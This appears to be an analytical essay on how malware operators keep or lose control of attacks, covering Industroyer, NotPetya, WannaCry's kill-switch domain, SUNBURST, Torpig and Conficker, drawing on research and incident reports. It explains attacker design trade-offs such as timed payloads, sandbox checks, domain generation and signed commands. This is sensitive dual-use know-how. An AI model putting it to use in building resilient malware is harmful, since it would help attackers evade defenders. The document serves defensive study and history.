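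An implant that deletes itself on day 7 cannot write a confirmation to the drive on day 14. To get one, the operator would have to keep a small part of the implant running for another week, or have it write a final report before deletion and hope that the engineer leaves the drive in long enough. Otherwise the operator would receive nothing, and could not tell whether the implant had deleted itself or the engineer had gone on holiday or lost the drive.

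These delays are tolerable for long-term spying. Many documents are still useful a few weeks after they were written, and an operator who wants different files can change the list on the next trip. If the operator wants to stop altogether, the delay usually means another week of copying and the risk that someone notices.

These delays are far too long for an operator to halt sabotage already under way. An attack that starts on Tuesday and wrecks a machine within an hour ends six days before the drive is next plugged in. The operator could still cancel an attack scheduled more than a week ahead.

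A time limit lets the implant shut down without a command from the drive. If this implant had a 30-day limit like Duqu's, and the operator renewed it on each trip, it could miss three renewals in a row and still receive the fourth in time. If the engineer never came back, it would shut down within 30 days of the last renewal.

### What the return path exposes

A seized USB stick can help defenders link the isolated computers in an operation to the internet-connected ones, because it has been plugged into both. Flame logged the name and network address of each infected computer that had used the stick, so an investigator who could read the log would learn which isolated computers to examine.

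The connected computer contacts the attackers' server, and defenders can detect or redirect that traffic. About six years after Fanny was created, Kaspersky sinkholed its server and saw more than 11,200 internet addresses contact it over five months. The count excludes isolated computers, which could not reach the server. The connected computer is also often an ordinary office machine that attackers enter through email. Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks* lists blocking email access on these connected computers among ESET's recommendations.

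Attackers can hide their link to the malware better by using a well-known service instead of their own server, but this still leaves traces. ESET found no outside server addresses in GoldenJackal's newer toolset, which sent stolen files through Google Drive and Outlook, but it did find three of the group's email addresses in the malware's settings. A sabotage tool that sends nothing back to its operators has no such accounts or servers to find, though investigators may still recover the USB drive that brought it in.

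Defenders see much less on the isolated side. Security companies discover much new malware from reports their products send back from customers' computers, but computers in an air-gapped network send none. ESET found that several of the 17 toolsets had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. It identified GoldenJackal's 2019 attack on the embassy only after finding the group's newer tools in May 2022.

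## Industroyer and NotPetya: attacks left to run without an operator

Sandworm, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU), spent years attacking Ukrainian organisations. Unlike Stuxnet's makers, it could reach its targets over the internet, so it did not have to build the whole plan into the malware in advance. In three of its best-known attacks, it still left the destructive part to run without further commands.

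The group had already tried working by hand in December 2015, when it cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, *The Subversive Trilemma*, describes how the operators typed in the commands that disconnected about thirty substations. They also flooded the power companies' telephone lines with calls, and ninety minutes later they tried to wipe the affected computers. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

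To work this way, the operators needed a link into the companies' networks until the last minute. According to Maschmeyer, they kept it mainly through luck. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none acted on it. A more alert company could have prevented the attack by changing its passwords and removing the malware. On a closely watched network, every message risks getting the malware found and removed, so an attacker who expects better defences may prefer to send in the whole plan once and then stop communicating.

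An attack on many machines also leaves an operator little time to send orders. One Ukrainian security specialist estimated that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. At one minute per computer, a single operator would have needed 347 days without a break. Sending one order to all of them would be much quicker, but the computers would have to retrieve it at about the same time. Otherwise, some owners might hear about the attack and unplug their computers before the order arrived.

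### Industroyer: a backdoor for orders, a timer for the attack

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation near Kyiv lost power, and the city's grid lost about 203 megawatts. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, identifies the site as the Pivnichna substation of Ukraine's national power company. ESET (2017) analysed the malware, which it named Industroyer, and said that it could carry out such an attack but that nobody had yet confirmed its role in the outage. ESET had alerted the industrial security company Dragos a few days before publishing, and Dragos found more samples. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* confirmed that the attackers had used this malware at the substation.

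*Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017) describes Industroyer as a set of programs that included a main backdoor, an additional backdoor, a launcher, four payloads and a program for wiping data. The operators could use the main backdoor to send orders into the power company's network and install the other parts. The launcher started the payloads at a time the operators had set in advance. Each payload used a different industrial protocol, a standard format for messages between control computers and equipment, to operate switches and circuit breakers directly.

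The operators could therefore direct the intrusion for as long as they liked and still have a timer trigger the blackout. Until the set time, they could presumably have cancelled the attack by using the backdoor to remove or replace the launcher. After that, the payloads did not need the backdoor, so cutting its connection would not have stopped them.

The timer had a disadvantage for the attackers too, because nobody was there to correct a mistake. Sandworm apparently wanted to do lasting damage by disabling protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when a fault threatens it. But the control system reversed network addresses when it carried out commands. According to a later Dragos analysis that Maschmeyer cites, the programmers had missed this, so the malware used the wrong addresses and the equipment could not process its messages. An operator at a keyboard might have noticed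 that the relays were not responding and tried again.

Staff restored power in an hour and a quarter, much faster than the year before. Automation was at most part of the reason. The power company had learned from the 2015 attack and switched quickly to manual control, and the attackers had hit one substation instead of about thirty.

### Industroyer2: sixteen days from build to deadline

Sandworm tried again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ESET (2022) concluded with high confidence that the new program, Industroyer2, came from the same source code as one of the 2016 payloads. It used only one of the four protocols. Its makers wrote detailed settings into the program itself, including a list of addresses for the stations it was meant to control (MITRE ATT&CK, *Industroyer2*, 2023).

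Computer Weekly points out that the operators would have had to rebuild the program for each new victim, or if the original victim changed its network. Like Stuxnet's target checks, the program's equipment list would probably have kept a stray copy from doing much harm elsewhere, because the copy would not have found the listed equipment.

The program was built on 23 March 2022, according to its timestamp. Windows' built-in task scheduler was set to start it on Friday 8 April at 16:10 UTC, or 7:10 pm in Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the company's network by February, according to Security Affairs' report of an account by the Ukrainian government's incident response team.

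Government experts detected the attack and neutralised it with help from ESET and Microsoft. Accounts agree that the defenders succeeded but differ on whether Industroyer2 ever ran. According to MITRE ATT&CK, defenders discovered it before its deployment and it had no impact, while ESET describes it as deployed and executed by the scheduled task.

Blocking outside connections would not have been enough, because the task needed no signal to start. Ukraine's defenders had to find the program or protect the equipment before the start time. But a program that waits on a disk can be found, and deleting it ends the attack. The defenders had up to sixteen days after the build date to do this, and more than a month to notice the earlier intrusion.

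### NotPetya: a selective way in and an indiscriminate worm

Sandworm began the NotPetya operation with unusually good control over whom it attacked. Many companies in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by Intellect Service. Sandworm broke into Intellect Service's update server and hid a backdoor in genuine updates, which customers' computers installed automatically.

ESET (2017) found that the backdoor got its orders through M.E.Doc's regular update checks rather than from a separate server, so its callbacks looked like the traffic customers expected. It also collected email settings, passwords and the official identification number that each company doing business in Ukraine has. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers knew exactly which organisations had the compromised software and could adapt their tactics to each one. They could in principle have attacked only a few chosen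 companies.

The attackers distributed malware through M.E.Doc at least twice. In May 2017 they sent out XData, ransomware that infected 134 victims and caused minor disruption. On 27 June they released NotPetya, a worm that spread partly through the leaked exploit WannaCry had used the month before. It encrypted disks and displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to recover the data. Maschmeyer thinks the demand was a deception.

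The operators' selective access ended with the first infections. NotPetya did not check for commands, so they could not send its copies a command to stop. They could still have used the backdoor in the M.E.Doc accounting software to reach computers that ran it, at least until the worm disabled those computers. But NotPetya also copied itself to computers without M.E.Doc, which did not have the backdoor.

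ESET (2018) traced the start of the outbreak to companies infected with the group's backdoor. The worm then spread through network connections between offices and business partners. Fortune (2018) lists victims in Europe, the United States, Australia and Russia, and a Ukrainian government adviser told Maschmeyer that the worm had reached 65 countries. The Russian victims included the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. TechCentral considered them likely collateral damage because Evraz owned a coal producer in Ukraine and Rosneft still seemed to have an operation there.

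### Where the ten billion dollars comes from

The usual estimate of about 10 billion dollars in damage from NotPetya comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired magazine in 2018. When the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack in February of that year, it had said only that the damage was "billions of dollars". Neither figure came with a breakdown that others could check.

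Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, searched public records and insurance data for NotPetya's losses and could account for about 4.9 billion dollars. Nearly 1.7 billion was insurance for the drug company Merck, about 1 billion was FedEx's loss at its subsidiary TNT, and 300 million was the shipping company Maersk's loss. Ukraine's share was at most 560 million. He assumed that companies which had published no figure had lost little, since a large listed company would normally have to disclose a serious loss. Half of the White House figure remains unexplained. That figure may be too high, or smaller and private companies may have had losses they never reported.

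About three quarters of the infections ESET detected were in Ukraine, but the country suffered only about a ninth of the losses Johansmeyer traced. Multinational companies are more likely to carry insurance and publish their losses, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, companies based in countries that were not at war with Russia bore most of the documented losses.

Johansmeyer estimates Russia's own losses at about 245 million dollars, but this figure is much less reliable. He took the losses at Maersk and Merck as a share of revenue, applied that share to Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and cut the result to a fifth because their main operations had kept going. He admits that any such fraction would seem arbitrary. His broader conclusion, that the damage was too small to change Russia's calculations, is better supported because he reaches it even after tripling the estimate.

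### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains such results with what he calls the subversive trilemma. He starts from the observation that hackers work through systems that belong to someone else, and usually need to stay hidden until the attack takes effect. This limits three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Attackers need time to find weaknesses and learn how the target works.
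- Intensity combines the severity of the damage with the number of targets. Wider or deeper access gives more people a chance to notice.
- Control covers both the hacked system and what happens as a result. The owner can throw the attackers out, and a system they only partly understand may not respond as they expect.

He argues that a gain in one of these tends to reduce the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time for reconnaissance, so they make more mistakes and can do less. If they push for two at once, each gain should reduce the third, so an attack that is both fast and severe would be especially likely to fail or escape their control.

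He tested the argument on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. He chose Ukraine partly because Russia had strong advantages there, including a shared history, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and years of practice. He reasoned that if the trade-off held even there, it would probably hold elsewhere.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
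|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 (Industroyer) | 31 months | One substation cut off | Relay attack failed; power back in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries |
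| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Limited spread; reversible encryption |

BadRabbit is the most useful comparison because it shared most of its code with NotPetya. Sandworm spent twice as long on it as on NotPetya and made the encryption reversible. According to Maschmeyer, BadRabbit also relied on people to install it by clicking on a fake update for Adobe's Flash Player. The attack was much more contained and achieved almost nothing.

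By his account, only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power, reducing Ukraine's 2017 economic output by about 0.5%. Ukraine still kept its pro-European course.

The pattern in the table is suggestive, but it comes from only five operations in one conflict, and some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The 31 months for Industroyer start in May 2014, when Sandworm sent its first emails to the power companies, so they include the entire 2015 operation. The additional work for Industroyer took about a year. Maschmeyer also acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction about what happens when attackers increase speed alone.

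He also uses "control" to mean much more than a working command channel, and measures it by early discovery, failure to produce the intended effect, the time defenders need to undo the damage, and harm to bystanders. In 2015 the attackers had live control of the substations, but the effect still lasted only hours because the companies' staff could operate the equipment by hand.

### Objections to the trade-off

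Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepted that the trade-offs exist but doubted that they come from subversion. He wrote that American commanders planning daylight bombing raids on Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control, and that nobody would call those raids subversive. He wanted to add secrecy as a fourth variable because some groups work hard to stay hidden and others hardly try.

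Healey's objection to Maschmeyer's verdict on usefulness matters more for NotPetya. He argued that most research covers one attacker and one target, while the most consequential operations hit thousands of organisations through a single weakness or supplier. NotPetya was one of these, and he thought it no coincidence that it was among the most successful of the Russian operations.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that a bomb's owner can calculate its destructive power in advance, whether or not the enemy knows it is coming, whereas a hacker depends on the target's own systems. He treated secrecy as a precondition for the whole enterprise and saw no need for a fourth variable. He also argued that larger attacks are more likely to get out of control and that large effects are not necessarily useful, asking what Russia would gain from shutting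 down the internet apart from mayhem.

An article in War on the Rocks applies Maschmeyer's three variables to US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organisation, and agrees that the command gives up speed for control and intensity. But it attributes this slowness to habits inherited from the National Security Agency, where operations unfold over months or years, and says the technology does not require such delays. If that is right, a better-organised attacker could gain speed without giving up as much control and intensity as Maschmeyer expects.

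### Did NotPetya's makers want a way to stop it?

Maschmeyer's reading of NotPetya holds only if the wide damage was a mistake. He quotes ESET's judgement that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also describes the damage as a mistake in *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power* (2024), a review of Maschmeyer's later book.

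Another interpretation is that NotPetya was a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine, and that the losses at Maersk and Merck were part of the message. Maschmeyer rejects this, arguing that there is little evidence for it and that observers have read so many different messages into Russia's attacks that none of them can have been clear. The second point is a good argument that NotPetya failed as a warning, but it may still have been intended as one.

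NotPetya's Russian victims and the more cautious design of BadRabbit are better evidence that Sandworm did not want NotPetya to spread everywhere. But 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group had learned to spare its own country.

Sandworm may also not have cared much how far the worm spread. It had a list of companies and a private channel to each of them, but it released a worm that spread without using either. It gave NotPetya no means of recovering the data, even for victims who paid. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and recklessness seems to fit the design better than a precise warning to foreign companies or miscalculation alone. Sandworm may have underestimated the spread and still have been willing to take the risk.

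What the lack of a stop signal in NotPetya meant to the attackers depends on whether they wanted to confine the damage to Ukraine. If they did, they gave up a recall they could have used in exchange for speed and scale. If they were content with damage abroad, a stop signal would mostly have been a liability, because the copies would have had to check for it and defenders might have found a way to block or imitate it while Ukrainian companies were still losing data. Maschmeyer counts harm to bystanders as lost control in either case, so his measure does not distinguish a group that lost control from one that never wanted it.

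He also counts the American response among the unforeseen consequences. The United States imposed sanctions on the GRU's leadership and in 2020 indicted six of its officers. Johansmeyer, however, saw no meaningful public response from victims outside the conflict. If Sandworm's superiors agreed with Johansmeyer, they had little reason to ask for a built-in way to stop the next worm.

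## WannaCry: a stop signal that anyone could send

WannaCry appeared about six weeks before NotPetya and used the same exploit, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The worm carried ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Each copy made one callback before doing any harm, and exited if it got a reply. On the first afternoon, a security researcher set up that reply without knowing what it would do. Setting it up cost him $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*.

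### The first day

Microsoft had fixed the weakness in March 2017, a month before the exploit leaked, but many organisations had not installed the update. Records of domain lookups show the outbreak beginning at about 8:00 UTC on Friday 12 May, which was 9 am in Britain.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, described his response to WannaCry in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on the blog he wrote under that name. At about 2:30 pm he saw reports of infections at hospitals across the country, then got a copy of the malware from a fellow researcher. When he ran it on a test system, it looked up a long, random-looking domain name that nobody owned. He registered the name and pointed it at his company's sinkhole.

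Salim Neino, Kryptos Logic's chief executive, later told Congress that this happened at about 10 am Eastern time, or 3 pm in Britain. By then, the worm had been spreading for about six hours.

While the registration was taking effect, Hutchins ran his copy of WannaCry again. It encrypted his test files and began scanning for other computers to infect. Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked him for the same copy but could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why because his servers were near maximum load.

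At about 6:23 pm Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. Five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption, which caused some panic. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins ran the malware again, and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain on his test system and ran it once more, and it encrypted his files. By then Kryptos Logic had been stopping the worm for about three hours.

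### What a reply changed

CERT-EU's *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017), an advisory from the computer security team of the EU institutions, explains that the program stopped if its connection check succeeded. Otherwise, it installed the ransomware and attacked other computers.

The result therefore depended on each computer's route to the internet. Many organisations send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server, and WannaCry could not use one.

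| Computer | Reply to the callback | What the worm did |
|---|---|---|
| Any computer, before the registration | None | Encrypted files and spread |
| Direct internet access, after the registration | From the sinkhole | Exited |
| Internet access only through a proxy | None, even after the registration | Encrypted files and spread |
| Behind a filter that blocked the domain | None, even after the registration | Encrypted files and spread |
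| On a network with its own server answering for the domain | From the local server | Exited |

Defenders usually block a domain that malware contacts, but this was a mistake with WannaCry because a copy that got no reply from its domain went ahead with its attack. Ullrich (2017) told administrators in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* (SANS Technology Institute) to make sure their computers could reach the domain without a proxy. A reader replied that his internet provider had cut him off that weekend because his phone's browser had looked up the domain. He pointed out that the provider's infected customers would not have reached it either.

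CERT-EU also suggested that organisations use a web server on their own network to answer requests for the domain. This made them independent of Kryptos Logic's servers and would have protected computers with no internet connection.

The reply did not restore encrypted files or immediately halt copies that were already running. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, an account of the first two weeks, the worm contacted the domain only when it started. It then looked for new victims for up to 24 hours, and checked the domain again when the computer restarted. A copy that started on Friday morning could have kept attacking other computers until Saturday morning, though the copies it planted on Friday evening would have exited if they could reach the domain.

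Neino gave a different explanation at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June, when the committee's chairman asked how infections could continue after the domain was registered. He said the spreading part of the worm was "not subject to the kill switch", which affected only the ransomware. That conflicts with CERT-EU's advisory and his own company's earlier account, in which a newly infected computer that reached the domain did not try to spread the worm. More likely, some copies got no reply because of a proxy, filter or temporary network fault, and went on attacking other computers.

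### Why the operators did not control the stop

Anyone who ran WannaCry on a test system or took the program apart could find the domain name. The name was unregistered, so anyone could buy it. Any working web server could give the reply, because the worm did not check who had sent it. Every copy of that version used the same name, so one registration affected them all.

The operators could have bought the domain name before the outbreak or in its first hours. After Hutchins registered it, they could restore the attack only by knocking his servers offline, getting the registration cancelled or releasing a new version. If the worm had required a signed command to stop, Hutchins could not have issued one.

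It was also predictable that someone would register the domain. Hutchins wrote that he had registered several thousand unused malware domains in the previous year. After pointing them at a sinkhole, he usually looked for a flaw that would let him stop the malware through its domain. In *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, published in the security publication Virus Bulletin, Grooten (2017) argued that researchers did this so often that somebody was bound to register WannaCry's domain, and that Hutchins was the first to do so.

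WannaCry had a second stop condition that did not depend on the domain. According to Ullrich, the program exited if it found a particular entry in the Windows settings, and another security company released a tool that created this entry. Like the similar value in Stuxnet, the entry protected only computers whose administrators had set it in time.

### Keeping one site online

The domain had to stay online for the stop to keep working. The worm checked it on each new infection and again whenever an infected computer restarted, so an outage would have let the worm start encrypting again. TechCentral published a warning that the stop would hold only "so long as the domain isn't revoked".

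Unknown attackers soon tried to cause an outage. The first used Mirai, a botnet known for large denial-of-service attacks, and others followed over the weekend. Kryptos Logic was used to such attacks on its sinkholes, but not to so many from so many sources. It withstood them with its own expanding network and help from its hosting provider, and had backup plans with Cloudflare and Amazon. In mid-June, Neino told Congress that the attacks were still going on.

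The worm's own callbacks made up only about 2% of the traffic reaching Kryptos Logic's sinkhole in the first two days. Much of the load on Friday afternoon came from a large, unrelated botnet that the company had sinkholed the week before. The botnet's traffic took up much of the spare capacity on the servers that were holding WannaCry back.

The police were another possible threat to the sinkhole. In a victim's network records, a sinkhole looks much like a criminal server, because infected computers connect to both. Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for helping make sure nobody mistook his servers for criminal ones.

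French police seizures after WannaCry affected bystanders. The worm communicated with its operators through Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides the source and destination of traffic. The Hacker News (2017) reported that police had seized at least six Tor relays from French hosting companies within two days of the outbreak. An activist called Aeris, who lost two of the relays, said police had acted on a complaint from the carmaker Renault, a victim of the worm. The relays kept no records of their users' traffic, so they were unlikely to help identify the attackers. If police had seized the sinkhole in the same way, they would have removed the reply that was stopping the worm.

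### What the sinkhole counted

Kryptos Logic's best-known estimate is that the domain averted 14 to 16 million infections in about two weeks. That total includes reinfections, so it is not a count of different computers. The company also had to make several assumptions to estimate the number of machines from the number of connections.

After removing traffic from denial-of-service attacks and other unrelated visits, the company found about 727,000 internet addresses that had probably belonged to victims. An address may be used by a single home computer or a whole business, and many of these addresses made hundreds or even tens of thousands of connections a day. Ordinary botnet malware may contact its server several times a minute, so the number of connections is a poor guide to the number of machines. WannaCry connected once each time it started. The company assumed that a typical Windows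 computer restarts one to three times a day, and concluded that high counts came from many infected machines sharing an address.

In one example, an organisation's first infection appeared on 18 May, and by 25 May it had made nearly 150,000 connections. Kryptos Logic estimated from this that at least 15,000 of the organisation's machines were infected, and in theory as many as 150,000. But about 6,250 machines could have made that many connections if each had been infected for all eight days and restarted three times a day.

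Reinfection makes the number of machines even harder to estimate. When the worm reached an unpatched computer and got a reply from the domain, it exited but left the computer vulnerable. Another copy could attack the same computer an hour later, and the sinkhole would count it again. Without the reply, the first attack would have encrypted the files, and later attacks could have done little more damage. The domain must therefore have saved far fewer computers than the number of infections it averted.

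Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, gave higher figures a month after the outbreak. He reported more than 60 million thwarted infection attempts, about 7 million of them in the United States, and estimated that they could have affected at least 10 to 15 million separate systems. He did not explain why he assumed four to six attempts per system. The largest case he cited, a hospital on the US east coast, had about 275,000 attempts in two days. A hospital is unlikely to have had that many computers, so most of those attempts were probably repeats.

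The company's estimates of the damage before the registration also differ. In May it wrote that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems. In June Neino said that 1 to 2 million might have been affected, and called the widely reported figure of 200,000 conservative. The sinkhole had received nothing before Hutchins registered the domain, so both estimates are projections from later traffic. Neither document explains the increase.

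Other errors lowered the count. Computers behind a proxy or a filter never appeared in it, although the worm could still encrypt their files. Because the sinkhole recorded only the copies it stopped, it is a poor source for how often the kill switch failed.

The data are much better evidence that the worm kept circulating. Jamie Hankins of Kryptos Logic later counted about 2.7 million connections from 220,648 addresses in one day, according to PC Gamer. Cloudflare was hosting the domain by then.

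Kryptos Logic thought the stop had contributed to this. Owners who saw no ransom demand had no obvious reason to look for an infection or install Microsoft's update. Their computers remained open to any other worm that used the same exploit, and CERT-EU noted that most of the other campaigns then using it had no kill switch. According to Kryptos Logic, WannaCry also delivered itself through a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which it planted before the check ran. The backdoor probably remained, at least for a time, on computers where the worm exited.

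### New versions with new addresses

Hutchins warned on the first weekend that the operators could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared within days, but those researchers reported still had a check. Matt Suiche, founder of the security company Comae Technologies, registered a second domain on Sunday 14 May. On Monday, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered another, for a version that was otherwise much the same. By 22 May, CERT-EU had listed four domains in all.

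Sophos, a British security company, later wrote that researchers had shut down a small number of variants by the same method. Check Point recorded about one connection per second for the new version, while Kryptos Logic's two-week estimate for the original domain averages roughly 12 per second, so the new version was active but much smaller. Kryptos Logic attributed the difference to organisations starting to protect themselves and researchers registering the new domains almost immediately.

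Changing the domain but keeping the check was an odd choice. Kryptos Logic suspected that somebody with basic skills had edited the original program. It argued that a person who wanted money or damage could as easily have disabled the check, so whoever released the new versions must have expected researchers to find the new domains. But the person may not have planned that far ahead. They may have believed that the check protected the worm from analysis and replaced only the domain, because the old one no longer worked.

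Registering a domain would not have stopped a version of WannaCry with the check disabled. Defenders would have had to rely on Microsoft's update, antivirus software and disconnecting infected machines, as NotPetya's victims did. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* reports that a retooled version was still circulating in company networks in 2022.

### A safety measure or a failed test

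WannaCry's makers may have included the check so they could stop the worm if it spread too far. This was the first popular explanation, and it would make the domain a kill switch in the ordinary sense.

Hutchins came to believe that the domain check was a badly designed defence against analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no harm, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the malware behaves as if it were online. An unregistered domain should not answer, so if it does, the malware is probably in a sandbox and can exit before the researcher sees what it does.

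Hutchins pointed to Necurs, older malware with a better version of this sandbox test. Necurs looks up five random domain names and exits if all five lead to the same address, so nobody can defeat the test by registering one name in advance. WannaCry used a single fixed name, so after Hutchins registered it, every copy that reached the domain reacted as if it were in a sandbox.

Kryptos Logic's post and Neino's testimony favour the same explanation, but Hutchins worked for the company, so these are not independent opinions. Neino also told Congress that the team had identified what looked like an anti-detection mechanism before registering the domain. Hutchins wrote that he registered it first and learned that evening what it did. His account is probably more accurate because he wrote it the next day, before Neino testified.

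Grooten found neither explanation satisfactory. He argued that malware authors know researchers register unused domains, and that there are much better ways to build a kill switch or detect a sandbox. He was also answering people who had suggested that Hutchins planted the check himself to become a hero. That suggestion isn't needed to explain the registration, since researchers routinely register such domains and any of several could have registered this one first.

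Grooten's objection is strongest if WannaCry's authors were careful, and they may not have been. Kryptos Logic described the program as humble ransomware with a powerful exploit added later. A hurried programmer could have written a poor kill switch or a poor sandbox test. The design fits a sandbox test slightly better, because such a test needs an unregistered name. In a kill switch, an unregistered name is a needless risk that the operators could have avoided by registering it first and keeping the server silent.

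The makers might also have wanted to protect their own computers. They could have set up a server on their private network to answer for the domain, much as CERT-EU later advised others to do. Neither Hutchins nor Grooten discusses this possibility, and there is no direct evidence for it.

Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the explanations:

- The program's history. Researchers knew of a version from February 2017. If the check appeared only when the makers added the worm, they more likely meant it to limit the spread. If they had already put it in a version that could not spread, it was more likely a sandbox test.
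- The makers' other malware. Symantec thought it highly likely that Lazarus, a group the FBI has linked to North Korea, was behind WannaCry. Neino declined to name anyone. A similar test with an unregistered domain in other Lazarus programs would support Hutchins.
- Preparations to use the domain. An account set up in advance to buy the name, or an attempt to buy it after Hutchins had done so, would point to a deliberate kill switch.
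- Developers' notes, source code or testimony from someone involved, which could settle the matter.

The operators did not register the domain on Friday morning, but this is weak evidence against a deliberate kill switch. They may have had one and seen no reason to use it while the worm was earning money. The later attacks on the sinkhole are no stronger as evidence, since nobody has established who launched them.

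### SUNBURST: a stop built into a spying tool

In December 2020, defenders used a similar weakness against a more careful group. The group had hidden a backdoor, SUNBURST, in genuine updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. Victims installed the backdoor with the update, as M.E.Doc users had before NotPetya. SolarWinds said that nearly 18,000 customers might have received SUNBURST.

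The security company FireEye published evidence on 13 December that the attackers had first compromised Orion in March. Three days later, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, the registrar of the attackers' main domain, had turned that domain into a kill switch.

SUNBURST looked up a name under that domain and checked the internet address it got back. According to iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'*, it shut down if the address was reserved for local networks or was in one of four other ranges. One of those ranges belonged to Microsoft. The defenders made the domain return a Microsoft address, and each copy that looked it up shut down.

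Computer Weekly suggests that the attackers probably listed the range because Microsoft controlled it, to better hide their activity. If so, SUNBURST resembles WannaCry as Hutchins explained it, because in both cases a precaution against being watched gave defenders a way to stop the malware.

SUNBURST's operators were more careful with their domain than WannaCry's. They had registered it and used it in a working command channel, so a researcher could not simply buy it. Defenders needed GoDaddy's cooperation and had to know which IP addresses would trigger the shutdown. But the implant did not require DNS responses to be signed, so whoever controlled the domain could stop it.

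WannaCry repeated its check every time it started, so the sinkhole had to stay online to keep stopping it. FireEye said that SUNBURST would terminate itself and prevent further execution, which suggests that each copy needed the stop signal only once.

The kill switch worked on old and new SUNBURST infections, but only those still contacting the domain. More seriously, the attackers had installed other backdoors in some networks, which did not depend on SUNBURST and kept working after it shut down. FireEye said the attackers had moved quickly to install them in the intrusions it had seen.

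The defenders could therefore most easily protect organisations that had received the update but that the attackers had not yet pursued further. Where the attackers had already switched to other implants, investigators still had to search the network for them and remove them one by one.

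## Conficker and Shai-Hulud: what happens when defenders cut the channel

The defenders who held WannaCry's domain could use it only to make new copies exit. Whoever seizes a full command channel can do much more, provided the malware does not check who is giving the orders. In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, seized such a channel, which belonged to a botnet called Torpig, and held it for ten days.

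### Torpig: ten days at the controls

Torpig stole bank passwords, card numbers and other personal data. Each infected machine found its server by calculating a domain name from the current week and trying it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of the three gave a valid reply, the machine tried a name calculated for the day, and then a few fixed names. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) calls this method "domain flux".

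All the machines produced the same names in the same order and accepted the first server that replied correctly. Torpig's operators therefore had to own a name near the top of the list before anyone else did, but they had not registered every name in advance. The researchers worked out the formula and bought the .com and .net names for three weeks, starting on 25 January. They used two registrars and two hosting companies, so when an abuse complaint got their .com name suspended on 31 January, the machines moved to the .net name and the researchers kept control.

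Every twenty minutes, each machine sent the server the data it had stolen. The server could reply with an acknowledgement or new settings, and the researchers could forge either, but they only sent acknowledgements. If they had not replied, the machines would have switched to the .biz domains, which the criminals already owned. The researchers considered sending blank settings, which might have cleared Torpig's list of target banks, but they could not predict the effect on a critical machine such as a hospital server.

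The researchers lost control on 4 February. Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig on the machines, had its own, better protected command channel. Mebroot's controllers used it to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different formula for generating domain names. The researchers did not know why the controllers had waited so long.

Torpig also allows an unusually good check on botnet counts, because each infected machine sent an identifier based on its hard disk. The researchers combined this with details such as the version of Windows, removed 114 visitors that looked like other researchers or curious outsiders, and counted 182,800 infected machines. Over the same ten days they saw 1,247,642 internet addresses, almost seven for each machine, mainly because many internet providers periodically change a customer's address. Within a single hour, the two counts differed by only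 1.3%. The number of addresses seen in an hour is therefore a fair estimate of how many machines are online, but a total over many days can be far too high.

### A new list every day, and a signature

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, had two protections against this kind of takeover.

Conficker used domain flux on a larger scale. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran report in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that the first version calculated 250 domain names a day and tried them every three hours. The second version, released in late December, had its own list of 250, spread over eight domain endings instead of five. Conficker's author or authors needed to register only one name to reach every infected machine that was online that day, so defenders had to take control of all of them.

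Conficker also protected itself by checking the signature on every new file, whether the file came from one of the day's domains or from another infected machine. An outsider who registered one of those domains could see infected machines connecting but could not make them run anything.
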